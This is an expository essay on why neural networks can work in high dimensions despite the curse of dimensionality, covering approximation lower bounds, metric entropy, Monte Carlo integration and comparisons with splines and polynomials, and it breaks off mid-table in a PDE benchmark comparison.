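# Why neural networks work in high dimensions: the curse of dimensionality and the structure that gets around it

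## Approximating a function of many variables

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable coefficients, and training sets those coefficients so that the formula reproduces a collection of examples. The study of networks therefore belongs partly to approximation theory, the field of mathematics concerned with how closely simple formulas can follow complicated functions and how many coefficients they need. Approximation theory is much older than neural networks, and its results on functions of many variables are mostly discouraging, because the number of coefficients needed tends to multiply with each added variable. Yet networks classify photographs with a million pixels, each of which is a variable, and predict the next word of a text from thousands of earlier ones. Researchers have several partial explanations for how networks succeed despite these results, but still disagree about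 which matters most.

The target function $f$ is an unknown function that takes $d$ numbers as input and returns one number. For a program that recognises dogs, $d$ is the number of pixel values and $f(x)$ might be the probability that a person would call picture $x$ a dog. Nobody can write this function down, but people have $n$ samples of it, which are inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ together with the values of $f$ there, usually with some noise. A method of approximation supplies a family of formulas with $N$ adjustable numbers, the parameters, and a procedure for choosing them, most often by making the average squared mismatch on the samples small. The goal is a small error $\varepsilon$ at inputs the method has not seen, either on average or, by a stricter standard, at the worst such input.

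Greater accuracy can require more parameters, more samples, and more training computation, but these three requirements need not rise together. A method that keeps every sample and answers each query with the nearest one needs almost no training but a great deal of data. A small network might represent the target very well with parameter values that no practical search would find. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, separates the questions in much the same way: which functions a network can represent efficiently, why gradient-based training (repeatedly shifting all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the mismatch) reaches useful solutions, and why large models perform well beyond their training sample. A theorem about one of these questions rarely settles the others.

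The parameter count can also be misleading. *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (2026) describes a network architecture that can make the error as small as one likes with only three parameters. This is possible because a real number has unlimited digits, which can hold any amount of information. So the count is meaningful only if each parameter has a limited number of digits, or if a small change in the target moves the parameters only a little. Ordinary networks have a milder form of the same problem. In their survey *Neural Network Approximation*, DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020) conclude that the flexibility of networks comes with a loss of numerical stability when one has to choose the parameters.

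### The grid

The most naive method is to choose 10 evenly spaced values on each axis, store $f$ at every combination in a table, and answer any query with the nearest entry. The table has 10 entries for one variable, 100 for two, and $10^{10}$ for ten, which still fits on a hard disk. A grey image of only 10 by 10 pixels has 100 variables, so a table for a function of such images would need $10^{100}$ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

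Ten values per axis is also very coarse, and a finer table needs many more entries. If we know only that the slope of $f$ stays below some limit (that is, $f$ is Lipschitz), a grid needs on the order of $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ evaluations to bring the error down to $\varepsilon$ everywhere (Donoho, 2000, *High-Dimensional Data Analysis*). Halving the error therefore takes 4 times as many evaluations in two dimensions and about $10^{30}$ times as many in 100 dimensions.

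No data set that anyone could collect would fill a 100-dimensional space, even thinly. A billion samples arranged as a grid in 100 dimensions give about 1.23 points per axis, and a trillion give about 1.32.

Richard Bellman, who founded the optimisation method called dynamic programming, called such difficulties "the curse of dimensionality" in the preface to a 1956 technical report (Ellis 2024, *The Curse of Dimensionality*). Donoho explains that Bellman was concerned with optimisation by exhaustive search, where a grid of spacing 1/10 on a 20-dimensional cube requires $10^{20}$ evaluations. In approximation and learning, the phrase means that the number of parameters, samples or computing steps needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with $d$.

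Bellman also looked for ways around the curse of dimensionality. Bellman and Dreyfus (1959), in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, needed to store functions of several variables on computers that could not hold a three-dimensional grid with 100 points per axis. They stored the coefficients of a polynomial instead and recomputed the function's values when needed, accepting more computing time to save memory. For a function of five variables, a grid with 100 points per axis requires storing $10^{10}$ numbers, compared with 3,003 for a polynomial of degree 10.

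That is far fewer numbers than the grid needs, but it helps only if some polynomial of degree 10 comes close enough to the target. A target with finer wiggles needs higher powers. A polynomial with every power below $m$ in each variable separately has $m^d$ coefficients, the same count as the grid, so the number again grows exponentially with $d$.

### Splines, polynomials and networks

A polynomial is a weighted sum of building blocks: the constant 1, the variables, their powers, and products of these. A spline consists of polynomial pieces that join at points called knots. When the user places the knots in advance, as is usual, a spline is also a weighted sum of building blocks. The simplest are tent-shaped functions that peak at one knot and fall to zero at the two neighbouring knots. In both methods, the user chooses the blocks before looking at the target function, and the data determine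 only the weights. The same is true of finite elements, the standard engineering method for solving physical equations, and of the other classical methods.

A network adjusts the blocks as well. The usual block is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns a number $t$ into $\max(0,t)$: negative numbers become zero and positive ones pass through unchanged. A network with one hidden layer of $W$ such units, a shallow network, computes

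$$S(x) = b_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{W} a_j \max(0,\; w_j \cdot x + b_j).$$

Each $w_j$ is a list of $d$ weights, $w_j \cdot x$ is the weighted sum of the inputs, and $b_j$ is a constant shift. A unit is zero on one side of a flat boundary and rises at a constant slope on the other. The boundary is a point for one input, a line for two, and a hyperplane in general. The numbers $a_j$ correspond to a polynomial's coefficients. The $w_j$ and $b_j$, which have no counterpart in a polynomial, determine where each unit bends and in which direction it rises. Training adjusts them together with the $a_j$.

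DeVore and colleagues show that a shallow ReLU network with a single input and $W$ units computes a continuous piecewise linear function with at most $W+1$ pieces, and that it can represent every such function with $W$ pieces. The network is in effect a linear spline with movable knots, which numerical analysts already knew and can describe with $2W$ parameters instead of the network's $3W+1$.

With more inputs, a shallow ReLU network no longer resembles a spline. A network with 10 inputs and 100 units has 1,201 parameters, but its 100 hyperplanes can divide the input space into about 19 trillion regions, with a linear output on each. A spline with that many pieces would be impractical to store. But the network's pieces are far from independent. Once the hyperplanes are fixed, every function the network can still produce lies in a space of only 201 dimensions, so changing the slope in one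 region changes it in a great many others. DeVore and colleagues also prove that with two or more inputs, a shallow ReLU network cannot produce a bump that is zero outside some bounded region. Its building blocks extend across the whole space, so it cannot adjust the function one place at a time, as a spline can. Whether that hurts or helps depends on the target function.

A deep network has several hidden layers, each of which takes the outputs of the layer before as its inputs:

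$$X^{(0)} = x, \qquad X^{(\ell)} = \sigma\!\left(A^{(\ell)} X^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell)}\right) \;\text{ for } \ell = 1, \dots, L, \qquad S(x) = A^{(L+1)} X^{(L)} + b^{(L+1)}.$$

Here $A^{(\ell)}$ is the table of weights in layer $\ell$, $b^{(\ell)}$ is its list of shifts, and $\sigma$ applies $\max(0,t)$ to every entry. A shallow network adds blocks together, while a deep one also feeds the outputs of blocks into other blocks, which can produce complicated functions with few layers. For example, feeding a tent function into itself repeatedly gives a sawtooth whose number of teeth doubles with each layer.

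With $W$ units in each of $L$ layers, the network has

$$N = (d+1)W + W(W+1)(L-1) + W + 1$$

parameters. The dimension $d$ appears once, multiplied by $W$. Three layers of 100 units on 100 inputs make 30,401 parameters, and doubling the number of inputs adds only 10,000 more. High dimension as such costs a network very little, then. The danger is in $W$ and $L$, since a network may need exponentially many units before it comes close to the target.

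### Universal approximation

The result that people cite most often for the power of networks is the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko and Ken-ichi Funahashi proved versions of it independently at the end of the 1980s, for units with an S-shaped response. Kurt Hornik extended it to other units, and Moshe Leshno and colleagues then found the exact condition. Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, sets out all four versions. Let $\sigma$ be the function that each unit applies, and suppose it is continuous and not a polynomial. Then for every continuous function $f$ on a closed and bounded region $K$, and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there are some number of units $W$ and some choice of weights for which the shallow network satisfies

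$$|S(x) - f(x)| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } x \text{ in } K.$$

The theorem fails if $\sigma$ is a polynomial, because a sum of polynomials of degree $m$ never has degree above $m$, no matter how many we add.

The theorem puts no useful limit on the number of units $W$, which may depend on $f$, $\varepsilon$ and $d$ in any way. It would still hold if the network needed one unit for every entry of a $10^{100}$-entry table. Berzal adds that the theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent will find the right weights, or that a network trained on finite data will do well on new inputs.

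Many other families of functions are universal too. Karl Weierstrass proved in the nineteenth century that polynomials of high enough degree can approximate any continuous function on an interval as closely as one likes, and the Stone–Weierstrass theorem extends this to many variables. Splines are also universal, as are lookup tables if one keeps refining the grid. DeVore and colleagues argue that universality "cannot be the main reason" for the success of networks, because every family of functions in common numerical use has it. This seems right, since a property that networks share with methods that fail cannot explain why networks succeed.

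### Choosing between curves that fit

Suppose the samples are $f(0)=0$, $f(1)=1$ and $f(2)=0$. The parabola $x(2-x)$ passes through all three points, and so does a tent made from two ReLU units, $\max(0,x) - 2\max(0,x-1)$. At $x=0.5$, the parabola equals 0.75 and the tent equals 0.5. At $x=3$, outside the range of the samples, they equal $-3$ and $-1$. The samples alone don't determine which curve is right, and adding any multiple of $x(x-1)(x-2)$ to either curve gives another that fits them. The parabola is the better guess if the samples are heights of a ball thrown into the air, but if they are someone's distances from home on a walk out and back at a steady pace, the tent is exactly right between the first sample and the last.

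A method's inductive bias is whatever leads it to produce one of these curves rather than another. Choosing to fit the polynomial of lowest degree makes the bias explicit. A network's bias is harder to identify because it comes from a combination of the architecture (the pattern of connections between units), the weights at the start of training, and the training procedure, which settles on one of the many sets of weights that fit the data.

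With a thousand samples on an interval, a method's bias hardly matters, since any two reasonable curves through such closely spaced points nearly coincide. With 1.23 points per axis, nearly every new input is far from every sample, so the prediction there depends heavily on the method's bias, meaning what it assumes about functions in general. A method that predicts well under those conditions must have a bias that suits the target function.

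On problems with a few variables, where samples can fill the space and the theory of classical methods is most complete, a good spline or polynomial is often far more accurate than a trained network. People turn to networks for problems with thousands or millions of variables, where no method can efficiently approximate every smooth function. This limit applies to every method of approximation, including networks, as *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) stresses, and the only way to avoid it is to work with a different class of functions or assume further structure in the target. So if networks do well on images and text, the target functions in those problems must have some structure that an arbitrary smooth function lacks, and networks must have a bias that fits it.

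## Why no method can approximate every smooth function cheaply

No method, known or undiscovered, can approximate every smooth function without suffering from the curse of dimensionality. One can prove this without examining any particular method. The proof only needs two functions that produce identical data but differ by a lot.

### Bumps in unseen cells

Dividing each axis of the unit cube into $m$ equal parts gives $m^d$ cells. Each cell contains a smooth bump that is largest at the centre, zero at the walls, and points either up or down. The signs of the bumps are the unknown part of the function. Each bump is only $1/m$ wide, and squeezing a function sideways by a factor of $m$ multiplies its $r$-th derivatives by $m^r$. If those derivatives must stay below a fixed limit, the bump can only be about $m^{-r}$ high.

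For $r=2$ it is easy to write such a bump down. Let $\psi(t)$ equal $8t^2$ up to $t=1/4$, then $1-8(t-1/2)^2$ up to $t=3/4$, then $8(1-t)^2$. It has height 1, its slope never exceeds 4, and its second derivative never exceeds 16. (The second derivative jumps at the joins, which a little rounding would repair.) In the cell with number $(k_1,\dots,k_d)$, the bump is

$$b(x) = m^{-2}\,\psi(mx_1-k_1)\,\psi(mx_2-k_2)\cdots\psi(mx_d-k_d).$$

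Its partial derivatives up to second order are at most 16 in absolute value for every $m$ and $d$, so all $2^{m^d}$ sign patterns give functions in the same smoothness class.

Any method that uses fewer than $m^d$ samples on one of these functions leaves at least one cell without a sample point, even if it chooses each point based on the earlier values. Flipping the sign of the bump in that cell gives a second function with the same samples, so the method returns the same answer for both. But the two functions differ by $2m^{-r}$ at the centre of the cell, so the answer is wrong there by at least $m^{-r}$ for one of them.

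This limit applies however a method turns samples into an answer. *Approximation of Functions* (Krieg and Ullrich, 2026) describes the ideal method, which chooses the middle of the set of all functions that fit the data. Even that answer is off by half the width of the set in the worst case.

An error of $\varepsilon$ thus takes about $\varepsilon^{-d/r}$ samples. With $r=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ this is $10^{d/2}$, which means 10 samples for two variables, $10^{10}$ for 20, and $10^{50}$ for 100, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. (Since $m$ has to be a whole number, the strict bound is $3^d$, or 9, 3.5 billion and $5\times10^{47}$.)

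### When we know the whole function

Suppose instead that we know the target completely and only have to write down an approximation with $N$ parameters. Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli showed in 1989 that this hardly helps. As DeVore and colleagues recount, they split an approximation into two maps. One map, $a$, assigns $N$ numbers to the target, and the other, $M$, turns $N$ numbers into a function. For a network, $M$ computes the output from the weights, and $a$ stands for whatever procedure sets the weights. Suppose $a$ is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the target moves the parameters as little as we like. Then on the class $K$ of functions with $r$ bounded derivatives,

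$$\sup_{f\in K}\; \lVert f - M(a(f))\rVert \;\ge\; C\,N^{-r/d},$$

where $C$ does not depend on $N$. Polynomials already achieve this rate, so no network can improve on the exponent as long as its parameters depend continuously on the target.

The same bumps show why. This time there are more than $N$ of them, and each can have any coefficient between $-1$ and $1$ instead of only a sign. The combinations whose largest coefficient has size 1 form the surface of a high-dimensional cube, which is topologically a sphere. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a continuous rule that assigns each point of this surface fewer numbers than there are bumps must give the same numbers to some pair of opposite points. In the same way, there are always two opposite places on the Earth with the same temperature and air pressure. Here the opposite points are a function $f$ and its negative $-f$. Both receive the same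 parameters and therefore the same approximation, so the error is at least $m^{-r}$ for one of them.

Without the continuity condition, the theorem fails. DeVore and colleagues show this by choosing a finite list of functions such that every member of the class lies within $\varepsilon$ of one of them, and drawing a curve through them all. A single parameter, the position along the curve, then describes any member of the class to within $\varepsilon$. This is useless in practice, because a tiny error in the parameter leads to a quite different function. But network training isn't guaranteed to be continuous either. Gradient descent might reach very different weights for two nearly equal targets, so the theorem may not apply to networks.

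### Infinitely smooth functions

A second weakness is that the constant $C$ may depend on $d$. If $C$ were 0.1 in every dimension, a single parameter might be enough for an error of 0.1, however many variables there were. This is why *A gentle introduction to approximating high-dimensional integrals with lattice rules* (2026) warns that a rate such as $n^{-\alpha/d}$ does not by itself imply the curse. In the strict sense, the curse means that the number of parameters needed for a fixed accuracy grows at least as fast as $(1+\eta)^d$ for some fixed $\eta>0$.

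The argument above gives a constant that does not shrink with $d$ when error means the largest error at any point. The exponent is the same for the root-mean-square error over the cube, but the bumps are tiny by that measure. In a 100-dimensional cell, at least some of the factors $\psi$ are small over most of the volume, and the root-mean-square height of their product is about $10^{-21}$ of its peak. A method that always returned zero would therefore have a very small root-mean-square error on these functions.

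The formula $\varepsilon^{-d/r}$ also seems to promise that enough smoothness cures the curse. With 100 variables and 100 bounded derivatives it gives just 10 samples. Novak and Woźniakowski (2009), in *Approximation of infinitely differentiable multivariate functions is intractable*, proved that this hope is false. They considered functions on the unit cube with derivatives of every order, where the function and all its derivatives stay between $-1$ and $1$. In any fixed dimension, the best achievable error for this class eventually falls faster than every power of $1/n$. Yet if $e(n,d)$ is the smallest worst-case error possible with $n$ measurements, then

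$$e(n,d) = 1 \quad\text{for all } n < 2^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}.$$

Always answering zero, without measuring anything, also gives a worst-case error of 1. So fewer than $2^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$ measurements do not reduce the worst-case error. This threshold is 1,024 for 20 variables, about $10^{15}$ for 100, and a number with more than 150,000 digits for a million. The result holds whether the measurements are samples, averages over regions, derivatives at a point, or any other continuous linear quantities, even if each is chosen using the results so far.

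The proof cannot use bumps, because a function whose derivatives of all orders stay between $-1$ and $1$ equals its Taylor series and cannot be zero on a whole region without being zero everywhere. Novak and Woźniakowski instead use polynomials such as $(x_1+x_2-1)(x_3+x_4-1)$, which group the variables in pairs and contain each sum $x_1+x_2$, $x_3+x_4$ and so on to a power of at most 1. Each sum ranges over an interval of length 2, where a straight line that stays between $-1$ and $1$ has a slope of at most 1. The derivatives of such a polynomial therefore never exceed its largest absolute value, so every one of these polynomials that stays between $-1$ and $1$ belongs to the class.

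With $s=\lfloor d/2\rfloor$ pairs there are $2^s$ free coefficients. If we require fewer than $2^s$ linear measurements to be zero, there are more unknowns than equations, so some nonzero polynomial satisfies them all. We scale it so that its largest absolute value is 1. The polynomial and its negative give the same data, so any approximation based on those data has an error of at least 1 for one of them. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, the same bound holds for every continuous choice of parameters, so it applies to networks under the same condition as before. Novak and Woźniakowski also prove the curse for average errors, including the root-mean-square error, where the bump argument fails.

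The threshold is lower on a smaller domain, though. On a cube with sides of 0.1, the proof has to group twenty variables at a time instead of two, which lowers the threshold for 100 variables to $2^5=32$. The growth is still exponential, but it starts much later. The curse can also depend on the kind of measurement. *Tractability of Multivariate Problems for Standard and Linear Information* (Novak and Woźniakowski, 2015) shows that a standard class of functions with derivatives bounded on average has the curse if the measurements are function values, but not if they can be any linear quantities. Learning from examples falls under the harder case because examples are function values.

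### Noisy samples

Real samples usually contain noise as well. Charles Stone found the best possible rate for this case in 1982. On functions with $r$ bounded derivatives, the expected squared error of even the best method falls only as

$$n^{-2r/(2r+d)}.$$

A rough calculation explains the exponent. Suppose we divide the cube into cells of side $h$ and fit a low-degree polynomial to the samples in each. The polynomial differs from the target by about $h^r$, which adds about $h^{2r}$ to the squared error. Each cell contains about $nh^d$ samples, so averaging reduces the squared error from noise to about $1/(nh^d)$. Smaller cells reduce the first error but increase the second. Balancing them gives $h=n^{-1/(2r+d)}$, and this choice of $h$ yields Stone's rate. Stone also proved that no method has a better exponent.

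For $r=2$ and a typical error of 0.1 (a squared error of 0.01), and ignoring constants, the rate implies 1,000 samples for two variables, $10^{12}$ for 20, and $10^{52}$ for 100. Each figure is a hundred times the number needed without noise. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) calculates instead how many variables 10,000 samples can cover. They are enough for four variables at an error of 0.1, but not even for one at an error of 0.01.

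Stone's bound needs no continuity condition, and it holds for networks of any size, however they are trained. A simple method can come close to the rate in the bound. In *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning*, Mhaskar and colleagues give a formula that matches the rate up to a logarithmic factor for periodic functions with evenly distributed inputs. The formula is a weighted sum of the sample values and requires no training. If we knew only that a target was smooth, we would have little reason to use a network.

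### Two apparent escapes

The theorem of DeVore, Howard and Micchelli limits only methods whose parameters depend continuously on the target, and some networks exceed that limit. Dmitry Yarotsky and others after him showed that very deep ReLU networks, with fixed width and depth proportional to $N$, can reach an error of order $N^{-2r/d}$ on functions with $r$ bounded derivatives. This exponent is twice that of polynomials, so by the theorem the networks' parameters cannot depend continuously on the target.

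Even at face value, this leaves the curse in place. With $r=2$, $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and ignoring constants, it reduces the number of parameters from $10^{50}$ to $10^{25}$, which is still far too many to use in practice.

The three-parameter network mentioned earlier looks like a complete escape. For a function of one variable between 0 and 1 its formula is

$$\theta_1\cos\bigl(\theta_2\cos(\lfloor\theta_3x\rfloor)\bigr),$$

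where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ rounds down to a whole number. The rounding cuts the interval into steps and numbers them 0, 1, 2 and so on, and $\theta_3$ sets how many steps there are. The inner cosine turns the step numbers into values with no simple arithmetical relation to one another. Multiply these values by $\theta_2$ and let $\theta_2$ run through larger and larger numbers. The products, read as angles, will eventually come as close as we like to any list of angles we choose. The outer cosine and $\theta_1$ convert the angles into heights. So some value of $\theta_2$ reproduces any table of heights, and one extremely long number stores the whole table. For ten steps with three digits each, $\theta_2$ needs about 30 digits or more.

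Similar constructions exist for many variables. Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek (2019), in *Efficient Approximation of High-dimensional Functions With Neural Networks*, describe networks with special activation functions that can approximate every continuous function of $d$ variables with only $d$ units in one hidden layer and $2d+2$ in the next. But the weights have to grow faster than any fixed power of $1/\varepsilon$.

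### Counting bits

In *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, Mao and Xu therefore count digits as well as parameters, using metric entropy, which Andrey Kolmogorov introduced in the 1950s. The metric entropy of a function class is the number of bits needed to describe any member of it to within an error $\varepsilon$. If $N$ is the smallest number of balls of radius $\varepsilon$ that cover the class, where a ball contains all functions within $\varepsilon$ of its centre, then the metric entropy is $\log_2 N$, because that many bits are enough to identify a ball containing any given function.

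No method can use fewer bits. A memory of $B$ bits has only $2^B$ possible states, so a method that reads it can produce at most $2^B$ different functions. To succeed on the whole class, the method must have an output within $\varepsilon$ of every member. Two bump functions with different sign patterns differ by $2m^{-r}$ somewhere, so no single function lies within less than $m^{-r}$ of both. A method with a smaller error than that therefore needs a separate output for each of the $2^{m^d}$ patterns, which takes $m^d$ bits. Setting $\varepsilon = m^{-r}$ again gives about $\varepsilon^{-d/r}$, this time without any assumption about continuity or how the method works.

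For functions of $d$ variables with $r$ derivatives bounded in the mean-square sense, the best possible error with $B$ bits is of order $B^{-r/d}$. Polynomials come close to this rate. Mao and Xu show that for a polynomial with $N$ coefficients, the number of digits needed per coefficient grows only like $\log N$, so the error with $B$ bits is about $(B/\log B)^{-r/d}$.

Very deep networks are much more sensitive to rounding. A small error in the weights of one layer can grow by a factor of up to $(W+1)M$ in each later layer, where $W$ is the width and $M$ the size of the largest weight. In the construction that Mao and Xu analyse, the bound on the weights also grows exponentially with depth. They find that about $N^2$ bits per parameter, or $N^3$ bits in all, are enough to control the error. In terms of the total number of bits $B$, the rate $N^{-2r/d}$ then becomes $B^{-2r/(3d)}$, which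 is worse than the rate for polynomials. They add that a construction that needs fewer bits might do better, but the metric entropy rules out any rate better than $B^{-r/d}$.

In practice, a network's weights typically have 16 bits or fewer. A network with $N$ such weights holds at most $16N$ bits, so its error on this class cannot fall faster than $N^{-r/d}$, whatever its depth. With 16-bit parameters, the three-parameter formula could produce at most $2^{48}$ different functions.

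DeVore and colleagues reach much the same conclusion from a different starting point. They think continuity alone is too weak to capture what numerical analysts mean by stability, so they require that both maps, from target to parameters and from parameters to function, magnify any change by at most a fixed factor. Under this condition, the error cannot fall at a faster power of the number of parameters than the rate set by metric entropy. Conversely, when error is measured in the mean-square sense, a stable method with $26n$ parameters can come within three times the smallest error achievable with $n$ bits, so parameters and bits are nearly interchangeable for stable methods.

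Mao and Xu conclude that the fundamental limit is metric entropy, not dimension, and they interpret the dimension-free rates of shallow networks on certain smaller classes in the same way. They are right about the exponents, but dimension still matters. For functions with a fixed number $r$ of bounded derivatives, the entropy exponent is $d/r$, which grows with the dimension $d$. Rates of this kind also omit constants that may depend on $d$, so the result of Novak and Woźniakowski remains the firmer evidence at a fixed accuracy.

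### Averages are easier

Not every question about a function of many variables is hard. Monte Carlo integration estimates the average of $f$ over the cube by averaging its values at $n$ random points. If $f$ stays between $-1$ and $1$, the root-mean-square error is at most $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension, so ten thousand points are enough to bring it down to 0.01.

Novak and Sengelen Sevim (2026), in *Optimal Quadrature and the Curse of Dimensionality for a Veronese Class*, point out that this bound holds for the same infinitely differentiable functions that no method can approximate from a small number of samples. Similarly, a poll of a thousand randomly chosen voters measures the balance of opinion in a large country about as well as in a small town, but it doesn't reveal how any particular person outside the sample will vote. Approximating a function is like having to know every person's vote.

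Randomness is essential here. If the sample points follow a fixed rule, someone who knows the rule can construct a function that it integrates badly. With random points, they have to choose the function before the points are drawn. Sengelen Sevim proved that deterministic integration of these functions does suffer from the curse of dimensionality, because the number of evaluations needed grows at least like $1.105^d$. This bound is mild for 20 variables, but for 1,000 it is about $10^{43}$ evaluations.

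Random sampling does not help approximation in the same way. In the bump example, a random sample much smaller than the number of cells misses nearly all of them, and in each missed cell a guess at the sign is right only half the time. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Curse of dimension*, many other problems that are intractable in the worst case remain intractable with random methods or for average errors.

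### The curse belongs to the class

All these lower bounds depend on the class of functions considered. For deterministic integration, Hinrichs, Novak and colleagues (2013) studied how the bounds on a function's derivatives affect whether the curse occurs, in *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions II*. In several cases, they found the exact condition on those bounds under which it does.

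Classical methods can also do better on a smaller class of functions. Sparse grids, which keep only a chosen fraction of the points of a full grid, reach an error of about $N^{-2}(\log N)^{3(d-1)}$ on functions whose mixed derivatives are bounded up to second order in every variable at once. The exponent of $N$ does not depend on $d$. But the condition is very demanding, since it limits derivatives up to a total order of $2d$, and by Mao and Xu's estimate the metric entropy of the class is about as small as if all derivatives up to that order were bounded. The logarithmic factor also grows quickly with $d$. For 20 variables the logarithm is raised to the 57th power, so the bound is not useful until $N$ is extremely large.

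If all we know about a target function is that it belongs to a class that suffers from the curse of dimensionality, Mhaskar and colleagues call the choice between shallow networks, deep networks and kernel methods "inconsequential". This is correct for worst-case guarantees, provided that when we count parameters, we also require them to depend continuously on the target or limit the number of bits used to store them. Some methods may still do better than others on a particular target, because a worst-case bound describes only the hardest members of the class.

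The hardest functions in the class are strange. The bump function in 100 dimensions has about $10^{50}$ cells, and the sign in each is independent of the others, so knowing the signs in most cells would not help predict the rest. A rule for recognising dogs probably has more structure than that.

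## Where networks lose: functions of a few variables

The lower bounds of the last section are no obstacle for functions of one or two variables. Approximating a function of one variable with four bounded derivatives to error $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-1/4}$ parameters, ignoring constants, or 1,000 for an error of $10^{-12}$. Classical methods reach this kind of accuracy in practice, usually within a second on a laptop. Trained networks usually have errors many orders of magnitude larger, more because of training than because of limits on what networks can represent.

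### How polynomials and splines get their accuracy

A polynomial written in powers of $x$ is awkward to fit, because the graphs of $x^{20}$ and $x^{22}$ are almost the same on the interval from $-1$ to $1$, which makes their coefficients hard to determine separately from data. Numerical analysts therefore use Chebyshev polynomials, which satisfy $T_n(\cos t)=\cos(nt)$. The first four are $1$, $x$, $2x^2-1$ and $4x^3-3x$. They oscillate between $-1$ and $1$ and look quite different from one another, and each coefficient can be computed separately, from its own integral.

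If we cut off the Chebyshev series of a function at degree $M$, the largest error is less than

$$4+\frac{4}{\pi^2}\log(M+1)$$

times the smallest error that any polynomial of that degree could have, a classical bound that Morrow, Penwarden and colleagues (2025), in *SUPN*, use in one of their proofs. For degree 100 the factor is about 6, so we lose less than one digit by not searching for the best polynomial.

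The smallest possible error depends on how smooth the function is. Dunham Jackson proved early in the twentieth century that the error falls at least as fast as $n^{-(k+1)}$ with the degree $n$ if the function has $k$ derivatives and the last of them is Lipschitz. If the function is analytic (equal to its Taylor series near every point), the error falls exponentially. A standard test case is the Runge function $1/(1+25x^2)$. A polynomial through evenly spaced points on its graph swings wildly near the ends of the interval. The function's Chebyshev series avoids these swings. Its error shrinks by a factor of about 1.22 with each degree, so each additional correct digit requires raising the degree by about 12, and degree 120 gives about ten digits. Replacing 25 with 400 makes the peak narrower, and each digit then requires raising the degree by 46.

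Splines become more accurate as their pieces get shorter. If the pieces have degree $p$ and width $h$, the error on a smooth function is of order $h^{p+1}$, so ten times as many knots make a cubic spline in one variable 10,000 times more accurate. With $d$ variables and $N$ coefficients, the error is of order $N^{-(p+1)/d}$. Michaud, Liu and Tegmark (2022), in *Precision Machine Learning*, measured roughly these rates in two and three dimensions. When the degree was high enough and the dimension low enough, the error fell to $10^{-16}$, the limit set by rounding in 64-bit arithmetic.

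Finding the coefficients is easy because the building blocks are fixed. Let $A$ be the table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the value of block $j$ at sample $x_i$, and let $y$ be the list of measured values. The coefficients $c$ that minimise the squared mismatch $\lVert Ac-y\rVert^2$ solve the linear system

$$A^{\mathsf T}A\,c = A^{\mathsf T}y.$$

With enough well-placed samples, there is exactly one solution, and a standard routine computes it directly, without a starting point or step size.

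### Why a network is harder to fit

The squared mismatch is convex, meaning that the mismatch of the average of two functions is never larger than the average of their mismatches. Averaging the coefficients of two polynomials averages the polynomials, so a search over the coefficients cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. This guarantee does not extend to networks, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average the functions they compute.

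The tent from the first section, $\max(0,x)-2\max(0,x-1)$, shows what goes wrong. It passes through the three samples $f(0)=0$, $f(1)=1$ and $f(2)=0$. Swapping its two units changes the list of weights but not the function, so the fit is still perfect. Averaging the two lists gives both units output weight $-\tfrac12$ and shift $-\tfrac12$, and the network then computes $-\max(0,x-\tfrac12)$. Its values at the samples are $0$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac32$ instead of $0$, $1$ and $0$. The error is therefore zero at both solutions but large halfway between them, and a network with many units has an enormous number of such equivalent solutions.

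The copies alone would be harmless, since any of them would do, but the landscape between them can also contain imperfect minima. Makridakis (2026) points out in *Variational Principles and Machine Learning* that training can even settle at weights from which no small change helps, although the network could produce a better function close to the current one. The non-convexity can therefore come entirely from how weights encode functions rather than from the problem itself.

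Bad conditioning slows gradient descent even close to a good minimum. Suppose the mismatch curves a million times more sharply in one direction than in another. Gradient descent must take steps short enough to avoid overshooting in the sharp direction, so each step covers only about a millionth of the remaining distance along the flat one. Getting ten times closer takes more than two million steps. Michaud and colleagues computed the curvatures around a trained network and found a few sharp directions and many nearly flat ones. They compare the landscape to a canyon in which ordinary optimisers bounce between the walls instead of moving along the floor.

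The result also depends on the initial weights. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Weights Initialization of Neural Networks for Function Approximation*, fitted the simple, smooth function $\sin(\pi x)\sin(4\pi y)$ with one architecture and nine common ways of drawing those weights. The relative error ranged from 13 to 89 per cent.

### Four equations with known solutions

Much of the practical interest in low-dimensional fitting comes from partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as temperature or velocity vary over space and time. Researchers have published many networks for solving these equations and often claim that they beat the standard solvers. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed the literature on equations related to fluids and found 76 articles that made this claim. Of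 these, 60 (79 per cent) compared the network with a weak standard method. They also found signs that negative results often go unreported. Some later work has been more careful, and Morrow and colleagues cite this problem as a reason for including polynomials in their tests.

Duvigneau (2026) compared networks and splines within the same framework in *Comparison of neural and spline representations for physics-informed learning*. Physics-informed learning inserts a formula with adjustable parameters into the equation and measures the residual, the difference between the two sides, at a set of sample points. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average squared residual small. The formula is usually a network, but the method doesn't require one. Duvigneau used both networks and B-splines, which are weighted sums of smooth bumps that each cover only a few knot intervals.

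The networks had one to five hidden layers of 8 to 64 units, and Duvigneau trained each five times from different initial weights. The splines had degrees from 2 to 6 and evenly spaced knots. All four test problems have two variables and an exact solution, so Duvigneau could measure the true error. The table gives the lowest root-mean-square error for each method, with network errors averaged over the five runs.

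| Equation | Network error | Network parameters | Spline error | Spline parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | $6.3\times10^{-5}$ | 12,737 | $3.8\times10^{-9}$ | 4,761 |
| Burgers, with viscosity | $9.2\times10^{-5}$ | 4,353 | $1.0\times10^{-5}$ | 17,689 |
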